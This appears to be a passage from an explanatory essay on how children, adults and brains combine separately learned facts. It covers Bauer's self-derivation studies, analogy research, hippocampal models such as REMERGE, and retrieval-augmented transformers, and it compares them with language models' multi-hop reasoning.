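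Guessing is easier for children who know more. One child chose Hawaii because she knew it has many volcanoes. A child who has heard only that dolphins click and squeak may also choose "click and squeak" when asked about pods, because the words are familiar. Extra practice would strengthen this effect, which may be why four-year-olds who practiced more did better than chance even when they had heard only one of the facts.

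### Forgetting a fact or failing to combine two

A child who can't say how a pod talks may have forgotten one of the stories. Bauer and San Souci also asked about the individual facts, so we can check for this and calculate something like a compositionality gap for children.

| Group | Children who recalled both facts | Of these, children who produced the combined fact |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 3 of 15 | 1 |
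| Four-year-olds, extra practice | 6 of 15 | 3 |
| Six-year-olds | 10 of 15 | 9 |

Forgetting explains most of the six-year-olds' failures. Of the five who couldn't produce the combined fact, four had failed to recall at least one of the two single facts. Most of the four-year-olds also forgot a fact, but of the nine across both experiments who recalled both, only four combined them. Among children who recalled both facts, the gap (the share who didn't combine them) is therefore 10% for the six-year-olds and 56% for the four-year-olds, though a difference of one or two children would change these figures a lot.

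The second experiment was designed to remove the memory problem. After each story, the experimenter repeated the key sentence and asked the child about it, up to four times if necessary. Immediately afterwards, 11 of the 15 children recalled both facts, but only six still did at the end of the session. Five children produced the combined fact, compared with two in the first experiment. That is a small difference between groups of 15, and the practice may have done more than improve memory.

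The multiple-choice results support this second possibility. Ten four-year-olds in the first experiment and eleven in the second could recall or recognise both facts. Five of the ten produced or recognised the combined fact without the extra practice, and all eleven did so with it. Bauer and San Souci speculate that repeating the sentences aloud made the children say the shared word, "dolphins", and so notice that the facts were connected.

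In a few cases, children produced the combined fact but then recalled only one of the two facts behind it. They may have forgotten the other after combining them, or the question about it may have been a poor cue. Testing each fact separately is therefore an imperfect measure of which facts a child could use to produce the combined one.

By age eight, children are much less likely to forget the individual facts. Bauer (2021) reports in the review *We Know More Than We Ever Learned* that eight-year-olds retained both facts 88% of the time and answered 75% of the open-ended questions. If the two figures describe the same questions, the children combined the facts about 85% of the time when they remembered both.

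### Older children and classrooms

Listening to picture stories in a laboratory is an unusually supportive way to learn. In *Going beyond the lesson*, Esposito and Bauer (2016) moved the task into schools, teaching the related facts in separate classroom lessons to 278 children, the youngest in kindergarten. According to Bauer's review, success on the task was related to achievement in both reading comprehension and mathematics. Other classroom studies have used facts from the children's own science curriculum and included children from a wide range of social and language backgrounds.

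Children can combine two facts even if they don't learn both by listening. *Productive extension of semantic memory in school-aged children* studied seven- to ten-year-olds who learned facts through instruction or reading. It reports high success rates on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions when an experimenter read the facts aloud.

### University students

In *Young adults self-derive and retain new factual knowledge through memory integration*, Varga and Bauer (2017) gave adults a harder version of the task. Students read a long list of sentences on subjects such as art, history and biology, with the words shown one at a time for 0.4 seconds each. One sentence was "A popular sculpture made from a urinal is called Fountain." After two to four other sentences, they read "Duchamp's most well-known work is named Fountain." They then had to complete the sentence "Duchamp's most popular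 work consisted of a…"

Nobody told the students that any of the sentences were related. They thought the study was about whether people remember facts better in some subjects than others, and after each sentence they pressed a button to say whether they already knew the fact. The first experiment, with 31 students, used 15 complete pairs, 15 single facts whose partner was missing, and 15 unrelated facts. Students answered far more questions when they had read both sentences in a pair than when they had read only one.

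In the second experiment, 117 students read 30 complete pairs and answered an average of 50% of the questions, with individual scores that ranged from 3% to 93%. So even within a fairly uniform group of undergraduates, some adults combine nearly everything they can and others almost nothing.

An earlier study by Bauer and Jackson (2015) used only multiple-choice questions. Students read pairs of facts, for example that animals active both by day and by night are "cathemeral", and that the red lemur is active both by day and by night. They then answered questions such as which word describes the red lemur. They chose the right answer 56% of the time when they had read both facts and 27% when they had read only one. With four options, guessing gives 25%. After correcting for guessing, students who had read both facts probably knew the answer to about 41% of the questions.

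That is lower than the 50% in Varga and Bauer's study, although choosing an answer is normally easier than producing one. A likely reason is that the answers were unfamiliar. Varga and Bauer instead used words that students already knew, such as "urinal", so that students could produce them after reading them once. The familiar words caused a problem in the multiple-choice part of their first experiment, where students did better than chance even with only one of the two facts, possibly because they chose a word they remembered seeing.

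None of these figures gives a compositionality gap for adults. Varga and Bauer didn't test the single facts after the students had read them, so a wrong answer could reflect forgetting, a failure to combine, or both. Forgetting alone could account for the average. If students remembered each fact independently 71% of the time, they would have remembered both facts for about half of the questions (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50), and they would have scored the average by combining them every time.

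The students also had unlimited time. They took an average of 4.5 seconds when they answered correctly and 13.5 seconds when they didn't, long enough to recall the two facts one at a time and then work out the answer. The experiment therefore measures whether people can infer a third fact from two others by any method.

### What predicts success

Bauer's review divides the process into five steps. A person has to encode the first fact, reactivate it when they encounter the second, integrate the two, select the information needed for a question, and derive the answer. A failure at any step leads to the same wrong answer, but different conditions affect different steps.

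To combine facts from two episodes, a person needs something in the second to bring the first to mind. In Bauer and San Souci's 2010 experiment, the same character appeared in both stories of a pair, and Bauer, King and colleagues noted the stories' high surface similarity in a 2012 follow-up study. In Varga and Bauer's experiment, the two sentences ended with the same word. Ordinary experience offers fewer such reminders, since a person may hear about dolphins at an aquarium and read about pods months later in an unrelated article. People may therefore combine facts less often outside the laboratory than in it.

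The four-year-olds who had practised the facts forgot many of them within 15 to 30 minutes. Lessons on related topics can be weeks or months apart, and forgetting should matter more over such periods because someone who forgets either fact can't combine the two.

According to Bauer's review, even eight-year-olds seem to depend on prompts to recall the first fact and connect it with the second. Adults made these connections before anyone prompted them, and those who made more connections also answered more questions. But an open-ended question also prompts people by giving them a reason to look for an answer. *Learning in Leaps* (Wilson, 2019) addressed this by giving young adults sets of four facts that formed two pairs. For half of the sets, they got an explicit prompt to combine the facts, and for the other half, a question on a related subject. Later work by Wilson and Bauer found that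 adults were more likely than children to derive new facts without being prompted. We don't know how often either group does this in daily life.

**Noticing that facts are related.** Varga and Bauer asked 78 of their students whether they had noticed anything odd about the facts, and 48 (62%) had realised that some were related. These students tended to answer more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.44. They also spent longer on the questions they got wrong, perhaps because they knew there was something to look for. Noticing may have helped them answer, but the survey came after the test, so the questions themselves may have revealed the connections. For example, a student who had just worked out that Duchamp's sculpture was a urinal would have had good reason to report that the facts were related.

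Four-year-olds who learned only the two necessary facts about dolphins correctly answered 13% of open-ended questions and half of the multiple-choice ones. When they also learned two more facts, about dolphins' fins and sleeping habits, they correctly answered none of the open-ended questions and did no better than chance on multiple choice. Bauer attributes this to difficulty in selecting the relevant facts, but some of the drop could come from forgetting, since four facts are harder to remember than two. Eight-year-olds still did well with the additional facts.

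Students in Varga and Bauer's second experiment already knew roughly a fifth of the individual facts, and those who knew more answered slightly more questions (a correlation of 0.18). Someone who already knows one fact has only the other to learn. In the first experiment, prior knowledge made no detectable difference when students had read only one of the two facts, which suggests that it helped them combine facts rather than answer without combining them. *Self-derivation of new knowledge through memory integration* (Varga, Cronin-Golomb and Bauer, 2022) also found that success varies with prior knowledge.

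*Cognitive correlates of memory integration across development* examined verbal comprehension, working memory and relational reasoning in 117 adults and 57 children aged eight to ten. In that study and a related study of children, people with better verbal comprehension tended to be better at self-derivation. Bauer's review gives correlations of 0.42 and 0.45 for two groups of children and 0.53 for university students, so verbal comprehension accounts for roughly 18% to 28% of the variation in self-derivation between people. Students who were better at self-derivation also had better grades two years later. These correlations can't establish whether combining facts builds a person's knowledge, whether knowledge makes combining easier, or whether both depend on something else.

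### Do people keep the facts they derive?

To test whether students remembered the facts they had derived, Varga and Bauer asked them the same open-ended questions again about a week later. The share of correct answers fell from 50% to 42%. When students were given four options for the questions they missed on the second test, they chose the right answer 51% of the time. Most students lost few answers, most commonly one or two out of 30.

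*Integrating across episodes* (2016) studied much younger children, aged four, and Bauer's review reports that after at least a week they could still access facts they had derived. The review describes retention in children and adults as involving "little to no forgetting", which is too strong for the adults, whose loss was small but statistically reliable.

A student who answered correctly after a week may have stored the derived fact, or may have remembered both sentences about Fountain and worked out the answer again. To tell which, researchers would need to test whether students could still recall the individual facts, or test people who had learned the facts a week earlier but never answered the question. Bauer has other evidence that derived facts become part of a person's knowledge, since children and adults in Wilson and Bauer's work combined them with further facts to derive new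 ones.

### Stories that people remember but don't use

Research on analogy gives a clearer example of people failing to use something they remember. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked people to solve Karl Duncker's radiation problem. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so their effects add up only where they meet.

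Some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that will explode if a large force passes. He divides his army into small groups and sends each along a different road, so that they all arrive at once.

Pedone (2001) summarises Gick and Holyoak's experiments. About 10% of people found the solution without the story, and about 30% did so after reading it. Once the experimenter told them to use the story, about another 50% succeeded, for a total of around 80%. *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, a textbook chapter, gives the same figures for the first two conditions but puts the rate after the hint at 75–92%.

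Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that to succeed before the hint, a person has to notice that the story is relevant and then apply it, while after the hint they only have to apply it. With Pedone's figures, at most three in eight of the people who could apply the story did so without the hint (30 out of 80), and some of those would have solved the problem even without reading the story.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because people could recall the story and use it as soon as they got the hint. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, people had memorised the story along with two unrelated ones, and they still used it much less often without a hint. The benefit of the hint also can't come just from having a second try. In another experiment, people read the story between two attempts at the problem, and they again used it much less often when nobody suggested it.

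Later studies confirm that the main difficulty is noticing. Novick and Holyoak (1991) write that studies in this field usually find a benefit from hints, and they list many that do. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that people did significantly better with the hint.

Using an analogy differs from chaining two facts. The facts about dolphins share an entity, and the conclusion follows from them. A person who accepts that pods are groups of dolphins and that dolphins click and squeak needs no further idea to say how a pod talks. In the analogy, the fortress and the tumour share only the roles they play, and the general's success doesn't guarantee that the doctor's rays will work.

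To use the story, a person has to match the fortress with the tumour and the army with the rays, a step that psychologists call mapping. The match is imperfect. In the story, the mines threaten the army, but in the medical problem, the rays threaten the healthy tissue. The solver also isn't told that there are many paths to the tumour, so they have to supply the counterpart of the roads. A general can split an army, but a doctor may need several machines to produce separate rays.

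The cues differ as well. "How does a pod talk?" contains a word from one of the stories, and remembering that story brings up dolphins, which leads to the other story. A question about a stomach tumour doesn't mention a general or a fortress. The low rate of unprompted success in Gick and Holyoak's experiments is therefore a poor estimate of how often people succeed in chaining facts, but it shows that someone can remember the relevant material and be able to use it, yet still not think of it.

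## When does human memory join separate facts?

A student who read Varga and Bauer's two sentences about Fountain could have linked them when she read the second one, or only when she had to answer the question. Her answer would be the same either way, so neuroscientists have tried to tell the two apart by scanning people's brains while they learn and while they answer. They have found evidence for both, and the timing seems to depend partly on how well someone knows the first fact when they learn the second.

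### The associative inference task

Most of this research uses pictures. A person learns that A goes with B and later that B, the bridge entity, goes with C. The person then has to judge whether A goes with C, although A and C never appeared together. *Hippocampal and Ventral Medial Prefrontal Activation during Retrieval-Mediated Learning Supports Novel Inference* (Zeithamova, Dominick and Preston, 2012) used sets such as a zucchini, a pail and a truck. Participants saw the zucchini with the pail, alternating with the pail and the truck. Each pair appeared three times, for 2.5 seconds each time. Participants later had to choose which of two pictures belonged with the zucchini.

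The 26 participants answered correctly for 91.8% of the pairs they had seen and 82.3% of the inferences, where guessing gives 50%. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 84% of the pairs and 65% of the inferences. Someone who remembers each pair independently 84% of the time will remember both pairs needed for an inference only 70% of the time, so forgetting could explain most of the failures.

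This task was easier than Varga and Bauer's, on which students averaged 50%. Participants were trying to memorise the pairs and only had to recognise the answer. The researchers also excluded three people who had learned the pairs poorly.

There are two main accounts of how people make the inference. In the first, called integrative encoding, seeing the pail with the truck reminds people of the zucchini, and they store a connection between all three. They can then retrieve the answer directly from the combined memory (*The hippocampus and memory integration*, 2017). In the second, the two memories stay separate until people need to recall and combine them to answer a question. *The hippocampus and inferential reasoning* (Zeithamova, Schlichting and Preston, 2012) describes this as the intuitive view of inference.

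### Joining during learning

In *Integrating Memories in the Human Brain*, Shohamy and Wagner (2008) scanned 24 students as they learned pairs of faces and scenes. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Alzforum, a news site about Alzheimer's research, illustrates the design with two faces, Mary and John. Students see Mary with an oak tree and with a sunset, but see John only with the oak. The experiment then tests whether they link John with the sunset.

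In students who made more of these links, activity in the midbrain and the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events, had changed in a coordinated way during learning. Their hippocampal activity during the test had no detectable relation to how well they did. Shohamy and Wagner conclude that the students had joined the memories while learning. But failing to find a correlation among 24 people is only weak evidence that they did no further joining during the test.

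The conclusion about John also doesn't follow logically from the pairs, because sharing one scene with Mary doesn't mean he shares her other one. The students were generalising from a similarity, much as the language models in Huang's experiments did with people who lived in the same city.

Zeithamova, Dominick and Preston looked for a more direct sign, the return of an old memory during new learning. They trained a classifier to tell from people's brain activity whether they were looking at objects or scenes. Then they compared moments when people saw two objects, such as the zucchini and pail. In some sets the third picture was another object, and in others a scene, such as a lake.

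The first time a pair appeared, the third picture didn't affect brain activity, since nobody had seen it yet. The second and third times, brain activity looked more scene-like if the third picture was a scene. The equivalent test with pairs of scenes gave the same result. People were evidently recalling the third picture while looking at the other two.

People who showed more of this reactivation also made more correct inferences (correlation 0.46). With 26 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.72, so the relation could be weak or strong. Reactivation could also help without merging anything, because recalling a pair practises it. People who remembered the pairs better made far more correct inferences (correlation 0.76).

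To deal with this, Zeithamova and colleagues controlled for memory of the pairs when they examined particular brain regions. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, activity that rose over the three presentations still predicted better inference (correlation 0.53). Falling activity in the right hippocampus predicted it less clearly (0.39), and the result for both sides of the hippocampus together was no longer statistically reliable. These results favour the view that people join facts while learning them, although the correlation of 0.46 for reactivation itself was not controlled for memory of the pairs.

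### Joining when the question comes

If the hippocampus merges related memories, it's hard to see how people keep similar events apart. Someone who parks in the same garage every day has to remember today's space rather than yesterday's. According to one long-standing theory, the hippocampus represents even similar events with very different patterns of activity, which reduces confusion but hides what the events have in common.

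Kumaran and McClelland (2012), in *Generalization Through the Recurrent Interaction of Episodic Memories*, offer a model called REMERGE that keeps the memories separate and still makes inferences. It has a feature layer, with a unit for each item, and a conjunctive layer, with a unit for each remembered episode. Connections run in both directions. The model gets from the zucchini to the truck as follows:

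1. The picture activates the zucchini's unit in the feature layer.
2. That unit activates the zucchini–pail episode in the conjunctive layer.
3. The episode sends activity back to the feature layer, so the pail's unit becomes active although no pail is on the screen.
4. The pail's unit activates the other episode that contains it, pail–truck.
5. That episode activates the truck's unit.

These steps overlap, because activity goes round the loop many times and changes gradually. The episodes also compete. If episode i receives input nᵢ, its activity is

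yᵢ = exp(nᵢ/τ) / (C^(1/τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ/τ)),

where the sum runs over all the episodes, τ sets how weak the competition is, and C limits their total activity.

Suppose τ is 0.5, C is 1, and there is one unrelated episode. At first only the zucchini is active, so the input is 1 for zucchini–pail and 0 for both pail–truck and the unrelated episode. Their activities are 71%, 10% and 10%, and nothing yet favours the truck. If feedback then activates the pail with a strength of 0.7, the inputs become 1.7, 0.7 and 0, in the same order. Pail–truck's activity is then 11% and the unrelated episode's is 3%, which is enough to favour the truck. With stronger competition (τ = 0.2), the same inputs would leave pail–truck with less than 1%. The model therefore needs several related episodes to be active together.

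The loop lets REMERGE use one store of memories for both hops, as a looped transformer does.

Koster, Chadwick and colleagues (2018), in *Big-Loop Recurrence within the Hippocampal System Supports Integration of Information across Episodes*, looked for such a loop in people. The hippocampus receives input from the superficial layers of the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and sends output to its deep layers. According to Cell Press, the journal's publisher, 26 volunteers learned pairs of photographs and then had to draw conclusions that combined pairs while in a 7-tesla scanner, which is powerful enough to distinguish the layers.

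Retrieved information appeared again in the superficial layers, where it could serve as new input to the hippocampus. Activity in the deep and superficial layers was also linked in the way the loop requires. The scans can't show that people would fail without the loop, but they make REMERGE's central mechanism anatomically plausible.

In *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*, humans and mice learned that a sound went with a visual cue and that the visual cue went with an outcome. When they later heard the sound, activity in the hippocampus represented the visual cue, which is the bridge, but not the outcome. In humans, the medial prefrontal cortex and midbrain represented the outcome. This counts against the idea that the sound had already become linked to the outcome during learning, and against a loop that completes both hops inside the hippocampal system.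 The hippocampus may supply the bridge while other regions complete the second hop.

### Speed and false memories

People who have already joined A, B and C in memory should judge whether A goes with C about as fast as they recall a pair they saw, while people who still have to combine two memories should take longer. Alzforum reports that the students in Shohamy and Wagner's study answered faster than expected for people working out the link on the spot. But speed alone can't show when people joined the facts, because a weak combined memory could also produce a slow answer, and a well-practised search could be fast.

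Longer chains give a better test. In transitive inference, people learn that A ranks above B, B above C and so on, then compare items that never appeared together. Distant items should be easier to compare if people have built a single ranking, because the items lie further apart on it, but harder if people follow the links one by one. *Hippocampal and medial prefrontal cortices encode structural task representations* uses these opposite predictions to tell the accounts apart. It also found that the right hippocampus was less active for inferences than for comparisons people had learned directly, whether or not they answered correctly. That doesn't fit a simple version of the retrieval account, in which extra searching increases hippocampal activity.

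Both accounts predict memory errors, but at different times. People who merge the pairs while learning may later believe they saw A with C. Stephan Heckers, a Vanderbilt researcher, told Alzforum that the students who generalised well seemed to have this kind of false memory. If people combine the memories only when asked the question, they should rarely mix up details of the two episodes before making the inference, but do so more often afterwards.

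Carpenter and Schacter (2017) used a modified associative inference task to test whether recombining memories at retrieval can cause false memories. *Reinstatement of item specific contextual details during retrieval* (2021) follows up this work and links these false memories to details of individual items that people bring back at retrieval. Banino, Koster and colleagues tested inference and memory for single episodes together in *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization* (2016), and also favour the retrieval account.

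The accounts are compatible if people sometimes do one and sometimes the other. *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures* found signs of merging when people finished learning the A–B pairs before they saw B with C, but not when A–B and B–C pairs alternated. People are more likely to recall A with B when B reappears if they have learned that pair well. Yet in the zucchini experiment, the pairs alternated and people still recalled the missing picture. So recalling a related memory may not be enough to merge it with a new one.

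People may also store the same event both as part of a combined memory and on its own. Someone who meets a woman in the park with a colleague's daughter may connect the woman with the colleague and also keep a separate memory of the meeting. *Episodic events are flexibly encoded in both integrated and separated neural representations* describes a proposal that the front of the hippocampus forms combined memories while the back keeps events distinct.

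### Delay and sleep

People may also join memories after learning them but before being asked a question. Ellenbogen and colleagues reported in 2007 that the ability to make transitive inferences can emerge after a delay that includes sleep. But sleep can't be necessary for every kind of inference, because Zeithamova, Dominick and Preston tested people after each scanning run, which lasted only about ten minutes.

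A benefit from sleep would fit both accounts. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays patterns of activity from earlier experience. Kumaran and McClelland cite a study of rodents in which this replay included shortcuts through a maze that the animals had never taken, and they reproduced the effect with REMERGE. *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* summarises work on mice which found that cells active together during rest formed a direct link from a first cue to a final outcome, which the animals could use later. But sleep could instead strengthen memories of the individual pairs, which in REMERGE is enough for inference to emerge without any memory that combines them.

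A more recent study, *Integration of overlapping sequences emerges with consolidation*, supports a role for delay by attributing the joining of overlapping sequences to consolidation, the process that stabilises memories after learning. The behavioural evidence was less consistent, since an indirect test of whether people had linked items within a sequence showed an effect of delay in only one of two experiments. A delay also combines the effects of time, rest and sleep, so isolating the effect of sleep requires comparing people who slept with people who stayed awake for equally long.

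### Bringing past episodes back into a model's context

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) applies ideas about human memory to language models. It starts from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze, ignoring its food and water. When the rats later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right places. The rats had learned something irrelevant to what they were doing at the time, which psychologists call latent learning.

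Lampinen and colleagues argue that training a network's weights mostly fails to do this, and they cite the reversal curse as an example. They propose retrieving the original text, such as "Plato taught Aristotle", and putting it back in the context, as people may do when they recall an episode.

The theory of complementary learning systems, which Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland have updated, holds that the hippocampus quickly records individual experiences while the neocortex slowly learns general structure. The theory originally explained why fast learning doesn't overwrite older knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues add that recalling an experience may let people use it in ways they didn't anticipate when they had it.

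They trained transformers from scratch with and without a retrieval component. For each problem, this component supplied at least one relevant document, and in most of the tests it mixed in irrelevant ones. There were four kinds of test:

| Test | What the model never practised | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 200 reversed relations, though it saw 19,800 others | From near zero to high accuracy |
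| Codebooks | Using certain codes, though it saw their definitions | From near zero to high accuracy |
| Invented categories | Reversals, syllogisms and other inferences | Small gain, clearer when word associations gave less help |
| Mazes | Going to 5 of the 20 objects in each maze | Clear gain, but still far from perfect |

In the codebook test, each of 4,096 codebooks assigned output symbols to the same 40 input symbols. Without retrieval, the model could recite a codebook's definition and apply any definition in its prompt, but it couldn't encode a message with codes it had seen only in a definition. As in Greenblatt's test with lookup tables, the model had the knowledge and the skill separately but couldn't combine them.

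Retrieval worked well only if the training documents gave the model practice at using one part of a text to work out another. When the researchers removed documents that contained both a relation and its reversal, accuracy on new reversals was only about 12%, even with the right document retrieved. In a similar version of the codebook test, it was about 6%. Irrelevant documents didn't help substantially, so the gain didn't come just from having more text.

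Despite the high scores, the results are less encouraging for two-hop questions. Only the syllogisms about invented categories required chaining two facts, and they showed the smallest benefit. Lampinen and colleagues think this is because the syllogism documents gave the model too little practice at using context.

The researchers also chose the relevant documents themselves, a setup they call oracle retrieval. Without it, a search for "Russ's spouse" might find the document about Russ's marriage but miss the one about Hay's birthplace, which doesn't mention Russ. The system would have to read Hay's name in the first document and then search for that name, much as REMERGE uses the pail to reach the second episode.

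The remedy Lampinen and colleagues propose resembles joining memories when a question comes. Adding inferences, as in Lampinen's earlier fine-tuning experiments, is closer to joining memories beforehand, which avoids a search later. They expect people and animals to use both strategies.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The picture tests had no time limit, so a participant could consciously recall the pail, think of what else went with it and then choose the truck. That is closer to a model's written reasoning than to a single forward pass. Such reasoning may not depend much on the hippocampus. *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* found no inference-related activity in the hippocampus when people deliberately built a ranking in working memory, the short-term store used for active thinking.

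The role of the hippocampus in latent learning is also uncertain. As Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge, damage to the hippocampus and surrounding regions impairs latent learning in some studies but not in others.

The materials also differ. A zucchini and a pail are related only by having appeared together, whereas "spouse" and "birth city" are specific relations with a direction. A person who remembers which pictures belong together can choose the truck without working out any relation between it and the zucchini. A language model usually has to name the answer instead of choosing it from options, and it has to follow the right relation at each hop.

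The pairs in these experiments also don't correspond neatly to either in-context or stored facts. Participants can't look back at the pairs, as a model can with its prompt, but they learned them minutes earlier and can often remember doing so. A language model has no comparable memory of reading a particular training document unless a retrieval system supplies the document again.
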